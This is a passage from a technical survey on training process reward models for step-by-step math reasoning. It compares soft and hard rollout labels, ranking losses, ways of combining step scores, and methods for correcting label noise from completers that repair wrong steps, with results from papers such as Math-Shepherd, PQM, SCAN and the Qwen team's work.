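Soft labels can also reduce the influence of uncertain estimates, but less reliably than Ma and colleagues argue. They say that labels near 0.5 produce weaker gradients, but the gradient with respect to the network's raw output is $r_t - y_t$, which is small for a label of 0.5 only if the score is already close to 0.5. If the PRM scores a step 0.9, a label of 0.5 pulls the score down four times as hard as a label of 1 pushes it up.

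Squared error, $(r_t - y_t)^2$, is also lowest on average when the score equals the average label, so the score has the same meaning. The Qwen team used it for soft labels. It penalizes confident mistakes less than cross-entropy does. Scoring a step 0.01 when its label is 1 gives a loss of 0.98 under squared error and 4.6 under cross-entropy. The ranking losses for sibling steps determine only the differences between scores, so a score of 0.7 has no fixed meaning.

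### Ranking the steps within one solution

Li and Li object that cross-entropy treats each step separately. Their process Q-value model (PQM) is instead trained to rank the steps of one solution against each other. They define a step's Q-value as the inverse sigmoid, $\sigma^{-1}$, of the probability of success after that step, so a 50% chance corresponds to a Q-value of 0.

The ranking assumes an ideal policy that usually follows a correct step with another correct one, and that succeeds more often after correct steps than after wrong ones. Each correct step removes one opportunity to go wrong, so the value rises. Each wrong step uses up an opportunity to recover, so the value falls. If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the correct steps in order, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the wrong ones and $Q_0$ is the value of the bare problem, then

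$$\dots > Q_{c_2} > Q_{c_1} > Q_0 \gg Q_{w_1} > Q_{w_2} > \dots$$

The practical version of the loss leaves out the order among wrong steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|} \log \frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w \in W} e^{Q_w + \zeta}}$$

$C$ and $W$ are the sets of correct and wrong steps, and $Q_{c_0}$ is $Q_0$, which Li and Li set to 0. Training raises each correct step's score relative to the scores of the correct steps before it and of every wrong step. The margin $\zeta$ raises the wrong steps' scores in this comparison, so the PRM has to score them well below the correct ones.

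Suppose a solution to the shirt problem takes off 25% correctly, then calculates the tax on the original $40. The PRM gives the correct step a Q-value of 1 and the wrong step a Q-value of −1. Without a margin, the fraction for the correct step is 0.67. With $\zeta = 4$, it is 0.11, so training keeps lowering the wrong step's Q-value. When that value reaches −7, with the correct step still at 1, the fraction is 0.72.

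Real completers don't always follow the ideal order. Sibling F restates the problem correctly and leaves the value at 0.5, while sibling D states a false price of $10 and raises it to 0.75. Li and Li tested the order with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 32 completions per prefix. Values were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. But they used only results after the fifth step, because the model that judged the steps was more likely to correct mistakes in earlier steps. Steps like D are probably most common among the steps they excluded.

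PQM doesn't need new rollouts. Li and Li trained it on Math-Shepherd's hard labels and compared it with PRMs trained on the same data with other losses. The table shows how often each PRM picked a correct answer from 128 solutions to a MATH500 problem, with each solution ranked by its lowest step score.

| Model writing the solutions | ORM | Squared error | Cross-entropy | PQM, $\zeta = 2$ | PQM, $\zeta = 4$ |
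|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 38.4% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 28.2% | 34.0% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 43.2% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.6 points is for Llama with $\zeta = 2$. At that setting, PQM does slightly worse than cross-entropy for the other two models. With $\zeta = 4$, PQM beats cross-entropy for all three models, by 2 to 8 points. Part of the Llama gap is because the cross-entropy PRM did worse when choosing among more solutions, falling from 43.6% with eight to 39.8% with 128.

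Much of PQM's advantage seems to come from the margin $\zeta$ between the scores of correct and wrong steps. When Li and Li removed this margin in a slightly smaller experiment, accuracy was 1.6 to 9.4 points lower than with $\zeta = 4$.

### Why training usually stops at the first error

Lightman and colleagues labelled steps only up to the first error, partly to keep their comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of supervision indicate that every step of a correct solution is right, and for a wrong solution the step labels add only the position of the first mistake. Stopping there also saved labour, since annotators didn't have to judge steps built on a false result.

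It also gives the scores a clear meaning. If the first error is at step $j$, cross-entropy over the steps up to that point is

$$-\log\Big[(1 - r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t\Big]$$

If each $r_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, the expression in brackets is the probability that the first error is at step $j$. Gadetsky and colleagues describe standard PRM training as maximising this probability for the first error's true position.

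The Qwen team applied the same idea to rollout labels by removing every step after the first one with no successful rollouts. They reasoned that the later steps' validity no longer matters and that including them could confuse the model. For example, giving a label of 0 to the correct multiplication that follows sibling B's false price would teach the PRM to reject valid arithmetic. The drawback is that the first step labeled 0 may be correct and have no successful rollouts only by bad luck, in which case the method also removes correct steps after it from the training data.

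Li and Li's experiments suggest that the discarded labels are of little use. The data they used marks every step after the first error as wrong. Training PQM to rank those later steps against each other lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 4.4 points at $\zeta = 4$. Ignoring every step after the first wrong one lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with solutions from MetaMath-Mistral but raised it by 1.2 and 1.6 points with solutions from the other two models.

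### Hard labels against soft labels

In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo and colleagues trained three PRMs on OmegaPRM data and measured how accurately each classified individual steps. The PRM trained on soft labels was 70.1% accurate, compared with 63.3% for hard labels and 64.2% for pairwise comparisons.

That result is hard to interpret because the paper describes the test set as small and built from MATH test problems, but doesn't state its size or who or what labelled the steps. The test measured correctness if people labelled them, but agreement with a completer if the labels came from rollouts. With rollout labels, the cut-off between good and bad steps could have favoured one kind of training. The test may also have been unfair to the pairwise PRM, since a ranking loss doesn't determine where that cut-off should be.

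The Qwen team, by contrast, found that hard labels worked better than soft ones, but only after filtering the training data. In an early trial with eight rollouts per step, their hard-label PRM picked a correct answer from eight attempts 65.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the soft-label PRM. Both had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. The two again performed similarly when trained on a set of 3 million examples. The team then halved this set by keeping only solutions where a language-model judge and the rollouts agreed about the first error. After this filtering, hard labels did substantially better on both tests.

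The team also varied how many successful rollouts a step needed for a hard label of 1. Both measures got worse as the requirement rose, so the best rule was to label a step bad only if all eight rollouts failed. A correct step with a value of 0.3 on a hard problem would get a good label 94% of the time if one success were enough, but only 19% if four were required. For sibling B, requiring four successes instead of one cuts the chance of a good label from 66% to 1%. On the Qwen team's data, mislabelling correct steps apparently did more harm than accepting wrong steps that the completer could repair. This may not hold with many more rollouts per step.

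Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that hard labels usually did better, and noted the disagreement with Luo and colleagues. When they used PRMs to select training solutions for two 7-billion-parameter policies, hard labels led to MATH scores about one point higher than soft labels did. On GSM8K, hard labels led to a score half a point higher for one policy and half a point lower for the other.

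They also built a label that falls between the two. For a step whose rollouts succeed with frequency $p$, it is

$$y = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\big(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\big)$$

As $\eta$ approaches 0, the label approaches the soft label. As $\eta$ grows, the label for any step with at least one success approaches the hard label of 1. With $\eta = 2$, siblings A and B get 0.88 and 0.29, and with $\eta = 10$ they get 0.97 and 0.79. The best setting was 1 or 2 on MATH and 15 on GSM8K, so neither extreme was ideal.

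Part of the conflict may come from how researchers combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*. (They are not the Wang and Li of *Math-Shepherd*, but their method, MiPS, labels steps from rollouts in much the same way.) They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on both kinds of labels and ranked GSM8K solutions by either their lowest or highest step score.

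| Labels | Solution score | Llemma | Llemma tuned on MetaMATH | Mistral tuned on MetaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Highest step | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Soft | Lowest step | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard | Highest step | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard | Lowest step | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

Hard labels do better by 0.7 to 1.4 points when a solution is rated by its lowest step score, and soft labels do better by 2.2 to 4.5 points when it is rated by its highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the lowest score, and the Qwen team multiplied the scores, which also gives low ones a lot of weight. These scoring methods therefore favoured hard labels in their best-of-N tests.

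This can't explain the ProcessBench results, because ProcessBench doesn't combine step scores. The more likely reason there is that ProcessBench measures how well a model judges whether steps are correct. After filtering, a hard label mostly reflects whether the step is correct, while a soft label still depends on how difficult the problem is. The Qwen team suggests that noise hid the difference between hard and soft labels before filtering.

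### From step scores to a solution score

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. This works for their PRM because each score estimates the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. They found that taking the minimum score worked about as well.

Value estimates should not be multiplied across steps, because the value after step 2 is already the probability that the whole solution will succeed. Multiplying it by the value after step 1 counts the same risks twice. Multiplying also penalises longer solutions. A step that only restates the problem, with a value of 0.5, halves the product even though nothing has gone wrong.

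Using the minimum step score has a related flaw, because a low early score may only mean that the problem looked hard at that point. Suppose a PRM scores two finished solutions to the shirt problem. One starts with sibling C, the valid but unusual choice to add the tax first, and reaches the right answer. The other starts with A but then calculates the tax on the original price.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
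|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1.10 = 44, then 44 × 0.75 = 33 | 0.375, 0.95 | 0.356 | 0.375 | 0.95 |
| 40 × 0.75 = 30, then 30 + 4 = 34 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ranking solutions by the product or the minimum of their step scores gives the wrong answer, because C's low value still counts against a solution that later succeeded. Ranking them by the last score gives the right answer.

Experiments generally favor using the last step's score when a PRM is trained on rollout labels. The Qwen team found that it worked significantly better than the product or the minimum for these PRMs, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language-model judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports the same difference between PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and those trained on PRM800K's human labels. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), the last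 score was also best for a PRM trained on soft labels. Luo and colleagues trained OmegaPRM on soft labels but multiplied its step scores, citing Lightman and colleagues' finding that the product and the minimum perform alike. That finding came from human labels, so OmegaPRM might have done better with the last score.

Using the highest step score is a less obvious choice, since one good step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that this method performed poorly, while the mean and the minimum did well. It probably worked for MiPS because soft labels tend to be lower at the start of a solution, so the highest score usually comes from a late step. With hard labels, almost any reasonable first step scores close to 1, so the highest score gives little information about how the solution ended.

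Using only the last few step scores can work better than using them all. Wang and colleagues tested MiPS on Python programs, treating each line as a step. Combining every step's score selected a working program 54.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for an ORM. Using only the last three steps raised the MiPS result to 57.8%. They attribute the difference to poor estimates for early steps, where success is hardest to predict.

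Relying on the last score turns a PRM into something close to an ORM, because no steps remain after the final answer. The hard and soft labels there are both 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Still, the last score of a MiPS-trained PRM beat a separately trained ORM in every experiment, even though the researchers had generated extra data for the ORM. They suggest that learning to score unfinished solutions helps the model generalise. The step labels therefore improve the PRM's scoring of the answer, but the last score doesn't check the steps. A solution that gives the shirt's price as $10 and later recovers to reach $33 can still get full marks.

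## How labels go wrong, and corrections that use the rollouts themselves

A step's label can be wrong because a few rollouts gave a poor estimate of its value, or because its value is a poor guide to whether the step is correct. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, $p$ the value after the step, and $\hat{p}$ the soft label. The error in the label is then

$$\hat{p} - c = (\hat{p} - p) + (p - c)$$

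The first difference is random error, which averages to zero and shrinks with more rollouts. The second is bias, which does not change with the number of rollouts. In the shirt problem, sibling D gives a false price of $10 but has a value of 0.75, so its bias is +0.75. Sibling C validly adds the tax first and has a value of 0.375, so its bias is −0.625.

### Why rollouts from a wrong step succeed

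The best-documented reason wrong steps get high values is that the completer corrects them. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the sixth step of a solution contains an obvious error, but the completer fixes it and reaches the right answer. Sibling D gets its high value the same way.

Some errors need no correction because they don't affect the answer. In the mask problem, the claim that there are two days in a day still led to the right number, 12. Two errors can also cancel out. If a solution to the shirt problem takes off $8 instead of $10, leaving $32, and a completer then adds $1 of tax instead of $3.20, the result is still the correct answer, $33.

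Guessing has the same effect when there are few possible answers, as on the true-or-false questions in StrategyQA. A completer that remembers the answer from its training data could make the labels even less accurate, since it may write $33 after any first step. Every step would then get a high label, so the labels would not show which steps are correct.

### Why rollouts from a correct step fail

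A completer may be too weak to finish a hard problem even from a perfect start. It may also handle one valid method worse than another, as with sibling C.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. If the key for the shirt problem said $34, rollouts that reach the correct answer would count as failures, and those that calculate the tax on the original $40 would count as successes. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAN* that adding some sets of synthetic problems to their training data made the PRM much worse. They suspect that many of those problems had wrong reference answers or no solution.

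### How more rollouts trade one error for another

As with sibling B, more rollouts raise the chance of a good hard label, $1-(1-p)^N$, even when the value $p$ is very low.

| Value after the step | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 97% | >99% | >99% |

The formula depends only on the value, so it treats correct and wrong steps alike. If a wrong step and a correct step both have a value of 0.05, then with 8 rollouts the wrong one gets a good label 34% of the time and the correct one gets a bad label 66% of the time. With 64 rollouts, those error rates become 96% and 4%.

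In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used problems with images to test whether requiring more than one successful rollout gives a better PRM. Their training set has about 565,000 solutions and 3.17 million steps, and each step has a success rate from 16 rollouts. They trained PRMs from two open models and scored the PRMs' step judgements against human annotations by F1 over individual steps.

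| Label used in training | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Good if at least 1 of 16 succeeds | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Good if at least 2 succeed | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Good if at least 3 succeed | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Soft label | 61.5 | 62.2 |

The loosest rule did best, as it had for the Qwen team. Li and colleagues suggest that stricter rules turn correct steps on hard problems into negatives. This would be especially harmful in their data because only 3.6% of steps are labelled bad under the one-success rule. Relabelling one step in a hundred as bad would enlarge that group by more than a quarter. If many of the added steps are correct, the PRM's few examples of errors become unreliable.

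### Steps with only one or two successes

Li and colleagues also show that good labels based on few successes are the least reliable. They call a step reliable if its true success rate is above some cut-off $\tau$, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that a step with $k$ successes falls below it:

$$\eta(k) = \Pr(p < \tau \mid k \text{ successes in } N)$$

The chance that a step is unreliable always falls as its number of successful rollouts, $k$, rises. For example, suppose a step is unreliable if its true success rate is below 0.2, and all success rates are equally likely before any rollouts. A step with 1 success in 16 rollouts then has an 88% chance of being unreliable. With 4 successes the chance is 24%, and with 8 it is 0.3%.

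"Reliable" here means likely to lead to the right answer again. A correct step on a very hard problem would count as unreliable, and sibling D as reliable. The calculation therefore covers lucky successes and rare repairs, but not wrong steps that the completer usually repairs.

To see whether these labels harm training, the researchers compared three ways of choosing a quarter of the solutions, using the InternVL model.

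| Quarter of the data used | Steps with a bad label | Average success rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 0.86 | 63.4 |
| Solutions with the lowest success rates | 12.6% | 0.60 | 64.2 |
| Solutions with both good and bad steps, where available | 11.0% | 0.72 | 64.7 |

Both deliberate selections beat the random one, probably because they contain three times as many steps labeled bad. The mixed set also beats the low-success set despite having slightly fewer such steps, which Li and colleagues attribute to its more reliable good labels. The gap is only half a point, so this is weak evidence that steps labeled good after few successful rollouts harm training much.

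Their solution is to leave out doubtful examples instead of relabelling them. They score each solution $x$ by

$$\mathrm{BIS}(x) = \big[g(1-g) + \alpha\big]\,R$$

where $g$ is the share of steps with a good label, $R$ is the average success rate of those steps, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. If half of a solution's steps are good and those steps succeed 60% of the time, it scores 0.18. A solution with only good steps and a 95% success rate scores 0.05, because it has no errors to learn from.

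Training on the top tenth of solutions by this score gave the InternVL model an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random tenth. The Qwen model needed the top quarter to match the full dataset. This selection reduces the computation needed for training, but not for generating the rollouts.

### How often the labels disagree with people

Ding and colleagues measured label errors using the 3,400 human-annotated solutions in ProcessBench. They used four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters as completers, with eight rollouts per step. They treated the first step with no successful rollouts as the predicted error and compared its position with the human annotation. Predicting the error too early counted as underestimating a correct step, while predicting it too late or finding no error counted as overestimating a wrong one.

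The predicted position was wrong for 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These rates are high partly because a single bad label can make the predicted position wrong. If a solution has ten correct steps, each with a value of 0.3, there is a 45% chance that at least one gets no successes in eight rollouts.

Ding and colleagues also sampled 16 complete solutions per question and called the share with correct answers the completer's self-confidence. Underestimates were concentrated on questions with low self-confidence. Overestimates were spread fairly evenly across questions for the Llama model, but for the stronger Qwen model they were concentrated on questions it usually solved. This fits the two causes, since a completer given correct steps fails mainly when the problem is too hard for it, and it needs some skill to repair an error.

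*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, by Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), compares hard labels from seven Qwen completers with human labels for each step of test solutions from PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%. In *Math-Shepherd*, agreement had reached 86% on grade-school problems, so the method appears to be much less accurate on harder ones. PRM800K's annotators also mostly saw convincing wrong solutions, which may be harder than average to label.

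A bigger completer didn't solve the problem. Among the general-purpose models, agreement was 61.0% with both 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and 63.1% with 32 billion. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 66.5%.

### Dropping questions that are too easy or too hard

A developer can avoid some label errors by choosing questions that suit the completer. Before building OmegaPRM's trees, Luo and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each of 12,000 questions and removed the questions where all 32 answers were right or all were wrong. They reasoned that a completer fails even from correct steps when a question is too hard, and succeeds even from wrong steps when it is too easy.

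This filter removes only the easiest and hardest questions. A question that the completer solves 5% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 rollouts, so it usually stays in, even though all eight rollouts from a correct step will often fail. A question that the completer solves 95% of the time is equally likely to stay in.

SCAN's filter is stricter for hard questions than for easy ones. Ding and colleagues sampled 64 or 128 solutions for each of 7,500 MATH training questions and kept questions with high self-confidence. They labeled every step good in solutions with right answers and ran rollouts only on those with wrong answers, which saves 80 rollouts for a correct ten-step solution. Producing the first 101,000 examples took 174 GPU-hours with a 1.5-billion-parameter completer.

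When the team applied its denoising method to ProcessBench, the share of solutions with a misplaced error fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen. Much of this drop probably comes from discarding hard questions rather than labeling them better. Qwen's smaller improvement fits its pattern of errors, because it overestimates most often on easy questions, which the filter keeps.

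Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a wrong step in a solution it accepts as fully correct. The risk is low on easy questions. On Omni-MATH problems, however, ProcessBench's annotators found wrong steps in about half of the solutions that reached the right answer, so using the same shortcut there would add many false positives.

### Judging steps relative to the question

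A low success rate is weaker evidence that a step is wrong when the question is hard, so two groups divide a step's success rate by the question's instead of requiring the same rate on every question. Sun and colleagues label a step good if its success rate is more than half the completer's rate when starting from the problem alone. If the completer solves a question 10% of the time, a step needs a success rate above 5%.

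Sun and colleagues chose the one-half threshold by comparing these ratios with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Some wrong steps had at least one successful rollout, so the ordinary hard label, which requires only one success, would have counted them as correct. They report that any threshold between 0 and 1 would separate correct from wrong steps better than this one-success rule.

SCAN uses the ratio as a soft label near the predicted error. Ding and colleagues had found that, on questions the completer usually solves, the predicted error tends to fall slightly too late. If $t_e$ is the predicted error, $\hat{p}_t$ the success rate after step $t$, and $S$ the completer's self-confidence, the label is

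$$y_t = \begin{cases} \min(\hat{p}_t / S,\ 1) & \text{if } t_e - t \le 2 \\ 1 & \text{for earlier steps} \end{cases}$$

Suppose self-confidence is 0.75, the predicted error is step 6, and steps 4 and 5 have success rates of 3/8 and 1/8. Ordinary hard labeling would assign both steps a label of 1. SCAN assigns them 0.5 and 0.17, so if the true error is step 5, the PRM learns to give that step a low score.

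The table applies both rules to the shirt siblings, using 0.5 as the starting success rate and assuming that SCAN's soft labels apply.

| Sibling | Correct? | Value | Ratio | Hard label | Sun and colleagues | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 25% off | Yes | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: $25 off | No | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C: tax first | Yes | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D: price of $10 | No | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
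| E: 25 cents off | No | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F: restatement | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rules correct the label for B and still accept C, which a fixed threshold of one half would reject. Neither helps with D or E. The ratio compares the chance of success before and after a step, so a wrong step passes if the completer repairs it often enough.

Sun and colleagues also replaced the count of successes with a weighted share. Each rollout's weight is its log-perplexity, which measures how unlikely its text was under the completer model. They intended this to reduce the effect of chance, but the formula gives the most weight to the least likely rollouts. If one of eight rollouts succeeds and its log-perplexity is twice that of the others, the estimate rises from 0.125 to 0.22. A rare repair of a wrong step could therefore raise that step's estimate more than it would with a plain count.

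They also averaged the estimates from two completers, which has a clearer rationale because the models may repair different errors. Their PRM, trained on only 50,000 steps, selected correct solutions for 57.2% of MATH500 problems when choosing among 128 solutions from Phi-3-mini. PRMs trained on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd data scored 56.2% and 48.8%. The Epic50k data differs from both datasets in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling rule.

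Ding and colleagues tested SCAN on ProcessBench. The table compares F1 scores for PRMs based on Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. SCAN-Pro adds data from two more completers, for a total of 197,000 examples.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| PRM800K (human labels) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
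| SCAN-Base | 73.8 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 56.8 |
| SCAN-Pro | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 19.9 to 59.1, is measured against the Qwen model acting as a judge without any PRM training. The Math-Shepherd row is a better baseline, though that dataset also came from an older, weaker completer.

SCAN-Pro's lead over the PRM800K model, which was trained on human labels, comes from the two easier test sets. On Omni-MATH, SCAN-Pro finds 37.8% of the errors, compared with 29.8% for the PRM800K model, but it correctly accepts only 53.1% of error-free solutions, compared with 86.3%. Its training data came from questions the completer usually solved, which may explain why it marks too many valid steps as wrong on harder questions.

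### Discounting rollouts that repair the step

To catch wrong steps like D, Xie and colleagues use a language model to read every rollout that reaches the right answer and look for a later step that revises the step being tested. If the model finds one, the rollout counts as a failure for the tested step.

Suppose all six successful rollouts from D state that $10 is too low and recalculate the price. None of them then counts as a success for D, so D gets a hard label of 0. Six successful rollouts from A that build on its price of $30 still count.

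The table shows how often the resulting labels matched human labels on PRM800K. Two general-purpose Qwen models took turns checking the rollouts.

| Completer | Hard labels | With 7B checker | With 14B checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.3% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 67.8% | 68.4% |
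| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

The check improved agreement for every completer, which supports the view that self-correction causes many false positives. But about three in ten labels still disagreed with the human labels. Detecting repairs can't help when the completer fails to reach the right answer from a correct step, and it may miss errors that cancel or answers that the completer guessed.

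Detecting repairs may account for only part of the improvement. The checker's instructions are to decide whether the step "is actually correct" and to consider the problem and earlier steps as well as the rollout. The checker can therefore reject a step it judges mathematically wrong, even if it finds no repair in the rollout, which makes this method partly an outside check on the labels.

### Relabelling with the trained model

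To deal with the remaining errors, Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on the corrected labels and then used its scores to revise them. If $y_t$ is the current label and $r_t$ the PRM's score, the new label is

$$y_t' = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - y_t| > \delta \\ y_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They trained a new PRM on the revised labels and repeated the process three times, with $\delta$ set to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1. With $\delta = 0.3$, if a correct step was labeled 0 by bad luck and the PRM scores it 0.8, its new label is 0.8. In the last round, they replaced any label more than 0.1 from the PRM's score with that score, so many training targets may be the model's own earlier predictions.

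This can correct random errors because the PRM learns from many similar steps. If most correct tax calculations are labeled good, the PRM will score a correct one highly even if it was labeled bad by chance. But if the completer nearly always repairs steps like D and the checker misses the repairs, the PRM learns to score such steps highly. Its scores then agree with the false labels, so the rule doesn't correct these systematic errors.

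In *SAPO* (2026), a related method, the PRM picks the likely first error, and the policy runs new rollouts from that step to correct its label before the PRM trains on it again. The new rollouts can correct an estimate that was wrong by chance, but if the policy recovers from a wrong step in most of them, the step will be labeled correct again.

Xie and colleagues tested each stage with about 128,000 training solutions. On ProcessBench, the average F1 rose from 30.4 with plain hard labels to 44.3 after checking for repairs (though the accuracies in the same results imply about 47) and 57.4 after relabelling. The PRM also found more errors without rejecting more correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, the share of first errors it found rose from 12.9% with plain labels to 32.9% after both corrections, and the share of flawless solutions it accepted rose from 54.6% to 61.9%.

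The corrections made the PRM much better at finding errors but helped less with choosing answers. When the PRM chose among eight solutions per problem from a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across four tests rose from 71.5% with plain labels to 75.9% with both corrections, barely above the 75.8% from a majority vote.

### Completers that check their own work

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write long solutions in which they question earlier steps, correct mistakes and try other methods, so using them as completers should make false positives more common. With eight rollouts, raising the completer's repair rate from 5% to 50% raises a wrong step's chance of a good hard label from 34% to 99.6%. Soft labels also become less useful for telling wrong steps from correct ones, because the success rates after each move closer together. A completer that ignored the prefix and started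 again would have the same success rate after every step.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) makes this argument and provides some indirect evidence. Yang, He and colleagues tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model to write long, self-correcting solutions, then used both as completers on the same 1,000 solutions. The two gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps. For comparison, two completers that each labelled 80% of steps good at random would agree on 68% of steps. Agreement fell as solutions got longer.

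This shows that the labels depend heavily on the completer, but not how many of the disagreements are false positives. One model might repair a wrong step that the other can't, or fail to reach the right answer from a correct one. A direct test would give the same human-labelled steps to a reasoning model and an ordinary one and count the false positives from each. Yang and colleagues didn't run one. The closest evidence is that discounting repairs improved the labels from the Qwen completers, and that SCAN found the stronger completer overestimated most on questions it could usually solve. Neither experiment used a model trained for long self-correcting reasoning.

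Using reasoning models as completers also takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU-hours to run eight rollouts from each of nearly a million steps. The solutions averaged 12,908 tokens for AIME problems and 2,339 for GSM8K.

Solutions that correct themselves create a second labelling problem. Suppose a solution gives the shirt's price as $10 and then corrects it to $30. Labelling every step after the first error as wrong penalises the correction, while stopping the labelling there gives the PRM no examples of corrections.

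This may explain how existing PRMs performed on two sets of solutions with right answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other each solution contained an error that was later corrected. The released Math-Shepherd PRM accepted 79% of the error-free solutions but only 27% of the corrected ones. A PRM from the Qwen team accepted 98% and 88%.

Yang and colleagues instead label a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. With labels from a language-model judge, a PRM trained on all the steps chose a right answer from 64 attempts on 79.2% of MATH500 problems, compared with 78.0% for a PRM trained on the same solutions only up to the first error.

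## Whether trained models notice wrong steps behind right answers

Training can average out random labelling errors but not systematic ones, so a PRM trained on rollouts may learn to approve the wrong steps that completers tend to repair. Researchers can test for this with solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, such as a solution to the shirt problem that gives $10 as the reduced price and still ends at $33.

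Some of these solutions contain no false statement. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flawed solutions behind one Qwen model's right answers into six types. In the type it calls "Miracle Steps", the model states a crucial result, or the answer itself, without any reasoning that leads to it. To catch these steps, a PRM has to detect that the reasoning is missing.

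### One base model, three kinds of labels

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared rollout labels with a model judge's labels on the same 860,000 solutions. The judge was a general-purpose Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. They also trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on PRM800K's human labels and on the original Math-Shepherd data.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
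|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Among the last three rows, rollout labels are best for choosing among eight solutions and worst for finding the first error, while human labels are the reverse.

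The best-of-8 half of this reversal is fragile. The rollout PRM leads the human-labelled PRM by an average of one point over seven test sets, but about two thirds of that lead comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level problems on which the two PRMs differ by 13 answers. On the other six sets, the average gap is about 0.4 points. Majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than any of the four PRMs. The ProcessBench gap of 16.4 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

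On hard problems, the rollout PRM misses most errors and also rejects many flawless solutions. On OlympiadBench it found 12.7% of first errors and accepted only 41.3% of the flawless solutions, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels found 24.7% and accepted 97.1%. Such rejections are to be expected when labels mark a correct step as bad whenever all eight rollouts fail. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data was too lenient instead, accepting 93.8% of the flawless solutions but finding only 7.4% of the first errors.

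### Why the two tests rank the labels in opposite orders

Suppose a best-of-8 test comes down to two solutions to the shirt problem, each with one wrong step. The first states a false price of $10, then corrects it to $30 and ends at $33. The second takes off 25% correctly, but then adds 10% of the original price and ends at $34.

A PRM that predicts value assigns a score of 0.75 to the false price and near 0 to the wrong final answer, so it picks the first solution and gets full credit. A PRM that judges correctness gives both solutions a low score and may pick either. This stricter judgement lowers its best-of-8 results, although it improves its score on ProcessBench.

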